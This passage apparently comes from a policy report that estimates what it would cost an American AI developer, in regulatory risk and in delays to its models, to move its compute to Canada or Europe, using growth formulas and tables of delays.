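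The government would find it harder to stop staff from leaving. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, apparently without objection from the US government. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that they could compete using only what they remembered. They would have to leave behind the weights, the chips and the company's cash, and taking confidential files without permission would be theft of trade secrets. The result would probably be a European start-up with very good researchers and little computing power.

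A last objection is that punishing a company in an allied country would harm the United States. Shamir points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so these countries have some power over American AI companies. Redwood Research expects Washington to limit the damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services, without sanctioning the host country.

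Allied countries could threaten to retaliate, but they would first need to agree on how, and a developer without access to banks or new chips could fail before they reached agreement. Their influence would probably be more useful in a planned move, because they could negotiate with Washington before the developer depended on the result.

### Which moves are open

The table gives the likely position in early December 2026. The delays are rough estimates of what a dispute would add to the construction times.

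| Form of move | Permission needed now | Possible US response | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or rent in Canada or the EU, and remain an American company | Probably none | Require a licence for new chips | None to 6 months |
| Ship installed chips to Canada or the EU | Probably only the owner's | Require a licence, or refuse one | 3 months to indefinite |
| Copy the weights to a site there | Probably none | Send a letter like the one in June | Weeks to indefinite |
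| Move the legal seat, but keep American data centres | None for the chips | Review any foreign takeover | About 3 to 4 months, or a ban |
| Leave completely against Washington's wishes | Consent, in practice | Freeze assets, cut off chips, prosecute executives | Indefinite |

An ordinary licence application need not delay a planned move. BIS has 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Construction takes about two to three years in the likely host countries, so a developer that applied early could have its answer long before the data centre was ready.

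A new requirement would do more damage if it arrived when the hall was finished and the chips were ready to ship. Based on the Carnegie model's figures, a six-month delay at that point would cost about $3.5 billion for a gigawatt, and the chips would lose value in storage unless an American site could use them in the meantime.

Lenders might not take that risk. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns them that licensing problems can affect construction schedules, revenue and the value of the collateral. If banks would not lend until the developer had a licence, the project would have to wait for the licence before starting construction.

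The rules could also change during construction, as the US government dropped the Diffusion Rule within four months of issuing it. A large foreign campus approved at the end of 2026 would reach a gigawatt in spring 2030 at the earliest, when the United States will have a new president. The developer might then need new permission to finish the campus, even if it had permission for the first building.

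## From lost computing power to later models

A developer whose foreign sites open late, or that loses its American ones, will release its next models later than if it had stayed. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that delay for a whole company. Leicht came closest in March 2026, when he wrote that replacement computing in Europe would arrive "years too late" and be orders of magnitude too small, but he did not estimate how far behind the company's models would fall. The delays below are this report's own calculations from published measurements of how fast computing power and algorithms improve.

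### Why a year without new chips can cost less than a year

Developers improve their models by using more compute and by finding better algorithms and data, which let them reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute combines the two, so it doubles if a developer gets twice as many chips or if its algorithms need half as much compute as before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast computing power grows and algorithms improve. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The figures for algorithms vary more. A 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining, the first stage of training, fell by a factor of three each year. A 2026 estimate for the whole training process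 puts the annual fall at a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes a tenfold annual fall as possible.

If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. A developer that adds no chips for a year but keeps improving its algorithms still triples its effective compute. It would normally have tripled it in six months, so it ends the year six months behind.

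Threefold growth in each seems about right for recent years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a ninefold rise in effective compute adds about 14 points to a model's score. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best models' scores had risen by about the same amount each year since September 2024.

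A developer short of chips can also divert some from serving customers to research, but the gain is limited. Anthropic spends about 66 percent of its compute budget on training, research and internal use. If it stopped serving customers, it would have about 1.5 times as much for research, worth a little over two months of progress. OpenAI used half its compute for inference in mid-2025, so the same step would have gained it nearly four months. Either company would lose its revenue. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety research as a separate use of compute, and a developer in a hurry might be tempted to cut that too.

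Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A developer left with a tenth of its computing power could therefore still train a model about as large as its last one, if it gave up nearly all its experiments and customers. The model after that would be weaker than it otherwise would have been, because the developer would not have tested ideas for it.

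### Calculating the delay

Suppose a developer's compute normally grows g-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency a-fold. If the developer moves, it keeps a fraction f of its compute and adds none for T years. If its effective compute starts at 1, after T years it would have (g × a)^T by staying but only f × a^T by moving.

The delay, L, is how far back in time the developer would have had that smaller amount if it had stayed. This means solving (g × a)^(T − L) = f × a^T, which gives

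L = (T ln g + ln(1/f)) / (ln g + ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The T ln g part is the growth the developer missed while it waited, and ln(1/f) is the compute it lost at the start.

This assumes that the developer's algorithms keep improving at the normal rate. If they stop improving for the same T years, the delay is longer:

L = T + ln(1/f) / (ln g + ln a)

In one example of a planned move, the developer keeps its whole American fleet, but its new sites open 18 months late. With threefold growth in both compute and algorithms, its models are 9 months late if its algorithms keep improving and 18 months late if they stall. The delay stays the same as long as every later site is also 18 months late.

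If a forced exit leaves the developer with a tenth of its compute and no new chips for two years, its models arrive about two to three years later. About a year of that delay comes from losing nine-tenths of the compute, and the rest comes from waiting for new chips.

The table repeats both examples with measured growth rates. The rate of 4.5 is the middle of the range for training compute, and 2.1 is a low estimate of algorithmic progress from a study described below. The delay for late sites assumes that algorithms keep improving; if they stall, the delay is 18 months in every row.

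| Yearly growth in compute and algorithms | Sites 18 months late | Forced exit, algorithms keep improving | Forced exit, algorithms stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 3.3 and 3 | 9 months | 25 months | 36 months |
| 4.5 and 3 | 10 months | 24 months | 35 months |
| 3.3 and 10 | 6 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 3.3 and 2.1 | 11 months | 29 months | 38 months |

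The delay depends less on the assumed growth rates than on whether the developer can keep improving its algorithms with so few chips. In the tenfold row, the delay after a forced exit doubles if those improvements stall.

### Does better software need more chips?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how time horizons would grow if compute grew more slowly. It is the closest study to this question, though it covers a slowdown rather than a move.

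They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that a developer improves its algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more experiments. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, that means growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. A developer whose compute grew half as fast as usual for two years would end up one year behind.

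Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. As expected, time horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with a similar slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

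They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. METR has since found that time horizons have been growing faster than the seven-month doubling used here, so the dates are outdated. Only the proportional relationship is relevant to a move, and it supports the longer delays.

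The model also rests on the strong assumption that only compute limits research. Under that assumption, neither human nor AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason to expect slower progress. They rebuilt small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. At that scale, the inventions they tested together made training only about eight times as efficient as with an LSTM, the standard type of network before Transformers. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

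Much of the gap disappears at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the researchers trained bigger models. When they extended that trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the total gain came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that researchers with little compute may miss ideas that would work well at scale.

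The study's largest models had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so its figures for big models are extrapolations. It also stops at 2023 and leaves out most of the newer work on reasoning. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a similar result from a University of Chicago team, which reviewed past research and found that the biggest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

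The best evidence on the other side is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett listed 36 inventions used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. About half needed no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

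The requirements are rising, but from a low base. If the trend continued to 2028, the median invention would need about 1,000 H100s. A site like Tydal could hold around 60,000 newer chips, so even a developer that had lost nearly everything else could run many such experiments at once. But Barnett's figures are a lower bound on what researchers used, because they omit failed experiments, secret work inside the leading companies and, in most cases, the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model.

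Barnett and Gundlach disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, but the Transformer is also the invention whose benefits grew most with scale. A developer with few chips could make the next such discovery, or read about it in a competitor's paper, and still benefit less from it than a rival with more chips.

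*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether researchers can make up for missing compute, and the answer depended on how it defined compute. Staff and chips could easily replace each other when it counted all research computing, but hardly at all when it counted only experiments close to the size of the largest models. In the second case, more staff would have been of little use without more large experiments. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established".

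*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI regulation, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. That figure is an assumption too, but it gives an estimate between the extremes. By the same rule, a developer with a tenth of its compute would improve its algorithms at about a third of the normal speed. A forced exit with two years and no new chips would put it about 2.7 years behind.

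Assuming a complete stall seems too pessimistic for one company on its own, at least for the first year or two. The company would have a stock of untested ideas and could learn from what its rivals published.

However, compute is becoming more important to research because AI models now do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by its models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that lost its chips would lose many of these AI assistants along with its experiments.

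### Planned moves to Europe and Canada

The table below applies the formula to the Carnegie timelines for planned moves, with threefold growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency. It assumes that the developer puts all its new capacity in one country.

| Host country | New sites open later by | Delay in models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 months | 5 to 10 months |
| Canada, Finland or France | Up to about 12 months | Up to 6 months, or 12 if algorithms stall |
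| Germany | 18 months | 9 to 18 months |

If the developer also needed a year to find and prepare its first Canadian site, that site could be two years late and the models one to two years late. The developer could avoid most of this delay by starting the search while its American projects were still under construction. Anthropic has contracts for new American capacity arriving in 2027 and later, so its growth would not immediately depend on new sites abroad.

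A developer would lose far less time if it put only part of its new capacity abroad. At threefold annual growth, two-thirds of a developer's compute is less than a year old. If a third of each year's additions went to Canada and arrived a year late, the developer would have seven-ninths of the compute it would otherwise have had. Its models would be about six weeks late, or nearly three months if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Leicht's proposal that allies host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing would therefore delay their models only slightly.

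### Forced exits

The forced-exit example assumed that the developer kept a tenth of its compute. That is a high estimate for Anthropic, because Tydal's 121 megawatts are only about a tenth of Tydal and New Carlisle combined, and Anthropic also uses computing from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. If Anthropic kept only 3 percent, two years without new chips would put it about 2.6 to 3.6 years behind.

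The two-year wait is also optimistic, because it is the time to the first chips in the early estimates for a large campus in Europe or Canada. The next table uses the supply dates from the sections on Europe and Canada for a developer forced out at the end of 2026 and left with a tenth of its compute. The early and middle dates are the same for both places. The table shows the delay just before the new capacity arrives, assuming the developer has received no other new compute.

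| New capacity | Wait | Delay if algorithms keep improving | Delay if algorithms stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, early (end of 2027) | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 100 MW, middle (late 2029) | About 3 years | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 100 MW, late, Canada (late 2031) | About 5 years | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 1 GW, early (spring 2030) | 3.25 years | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 GW, middle (mid-2032) | 5.5 years | 3.8 years | 6.5 years |

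The delays given for a gigawatt are somewhat overstated, because the first buildings of a campus open well before the last. The late European date for 100 megawatts, 2032, would give a slightly longer delay than the Canadian one.

A small first site would not help much. Suppose the developer had 2 gigawatts in America and kept 200 megawatts. Another 100 megawatts would increase its capacity by half and, at normal growth rates, recover about two months. A full gigawatt would recover about ten months, or more with newer, more efficient chips.

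The 2032 figure also assumes that a developer's compute triples every year until then, growing more than 400-fold, which probably cannot last. Slower growth across the industry might not shorten the delay. If compute and algorithms each improved only 1.5-fold a year, rivals would pull ahead more slowly, but losing nine-tenths of the fleet would set the developer back by 2.8 years of progress instead of one. The delay in mid-2032 would rise from 3.8 to about 5.6 years.

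### Does losing old hardware matter?

One objection is that the location of today's chips stops mattering after about two years, because by then the outcome depends on where the new chips go. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a developer's fleet triples each year, today's chips will make up only a ninth of it in two years. A developer that lost all of today's chips but received every new one on schedule would then have eight-ninths of its planned compute, and its models would be less than a month late.

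The objection therefore holds as long as the new chips arrive on time and have somewhere to run. If they all arrive a year late, then after two years the developer is six months behind if it kept its old fleet and about eight months behind if it lost it. The late deliveries therefore cause about three times as much delay as the lost hardware. After a forced exit, the new chips would arrive much more than a year late, and until then the developer would have only the old hardware it had kept.

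Old chips also matter before the two years are up. A developer that lost them all could not serve customers on the first day, and without customers it might not be able to pay for the new chips.

### What could shorten the delay

A developer can shorten its delay most by building computing capacity abroad before it has to leave. Raising the foreign share of its compute from 10% to 40% beforehand would cut the delay by nearly eight months. It would probably also shorten the wait for new capacity, since a company with several foreign campuses would have more on the way. Each month cut from that wait shortens the delay by about half a month, or by a full month if the developer's algorithms would otherwise have stopped improving.

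Training one model at several distant sites would make scattered capacity more useful. Ordinary training needs extremely fast links because all the chips share their results after every step, and each step takes seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Barnett cites two examples, DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1, as progress that could undermine rules aimed at large training runs.

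The amount of data looks manageable for an ordinary long-distance link. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send that between Norway and Alberta in just under three minutes. That would be far too slow to repeat after every ten-second training step, but acceptable every hour or so. It is still unclear whether the method works as well for the largest models, because INTELLECT-1 had only 10 billion parameters and combining changes less often can make training less efficient.

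Even without such methods, small sites can run experiments as well as serve customers. They can also do part of the later training, since many sites can produce practice answers for the model to learn from.

Only the technicians who maintain the machines have to be on site at a data center. Researchers in San Francisco can run experiments on a cluster in Norway almost as easily as on one in Indiana, so in a planned move, a developer could shift its computing without asking any researchers to emigrate. After a break with the US government, however, export rules or sanctions could stop American staff from working for the company remotely.

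### What could lengthen it

Lost revenue could keep widening the gap after the new sites open. If the developer could then afford only to double its compute each year while its rivals tripled theirs, it would fall about two months further behind each year, even with equally good algorithms.

Losing staff would also hurt the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier AI, and notes that their skills are rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading developers' headcount grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A company whose headcount stayed flat for two years would fall behind in staff as well as chips, and researchers without computers for their experiments would have good reason to accept a rival's offer.

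Anthropic's rivals might also get the chips, since cloud providers would hardly leave its American capacity idle and competitors are always looking for more. If one competitor with a similar fleet took over the nine-tenths that Anthropic lost, it would nearly double its compute and gain another three or four months on top of the delay calculated above.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but AI that helps build its successors could speed progress up. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would start to accelerate on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9 percent, though they think it has been rising. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a much stronger effect: once AI matches the best human experts in every field, research goes ten times as fast as it did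 when AI first fully automated programming. If research sped up like that while a developer was waiting for power in Alberta, a year's delay would leave its models much further behind its rivals' in ability than a year's delay does now.

### How large these delays are in practice

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A planned move that put a third of new capacity in Canada would set the developer back by much less than that. If all the new capacity went to Germany, the developer's models could be worse than ones its customers could get for free. A forced exit would set the developer back by at least six times the open models' lag.

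The open models also suggest that the formula may overstate the delay for a company following others. Many of the best ones come from China, which had 14 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025 by Grimm's figures, against 74 percent for the United States. With that ratio and threefold growth, the formula predicts a lag of about nine months, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. The comparison is crude, because national totals are a poor guide to individual companies, but a shorter lag makes sense because followers know which approaches worked and can train their models on the leaders' published output.

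MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tries to measure this advantage. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that was forced out and had a tenth of its compute for two years would end up about ten months behind instead of two years. The estimate is at the high end and relies partly on subjective weights. It also applies to a company that copies the leaders, which would be a large step down for Anthropic. Customers who pay for the best model would have little reason to stay with one ten months behind, at least for difficult work.

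### If every American company moved

All these delays apply to one developer leaving while the others stay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. If any one of them left, most American computing would continue. The company could be ruined, but users might hardly notice a delay in the best available models.

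If all the American companies left together, none of them would fall behind another American company, but the best models everywhere would come later. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they took part, one obstacle would be gone, because they could decide to ship their own chips. But the halls abroad would be far too small. The supply dates above are for one newcomer that gets the best sites in Europe or Canada, and most of the companies would have to wait much longer.

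Algorithmic progress would also be more likely to stall if all the companies lost most of their compute. A company that leaves alone can learn from the others, but in this case far fewer people anywhere would be running large experiments. The longer delays in the tables would then be the better estimates.

The main competitors would be in China. Going by Grimm's shares, China would have more AI computing than the American companies if they kept less than about a fifth of theirs. Even if they kept all of it but added none, China would catch up in about 18 months by tripling its own computing every year. American chip restrictions may prevent China from growing that fast, but they might be harder to enforce once the companies had left.
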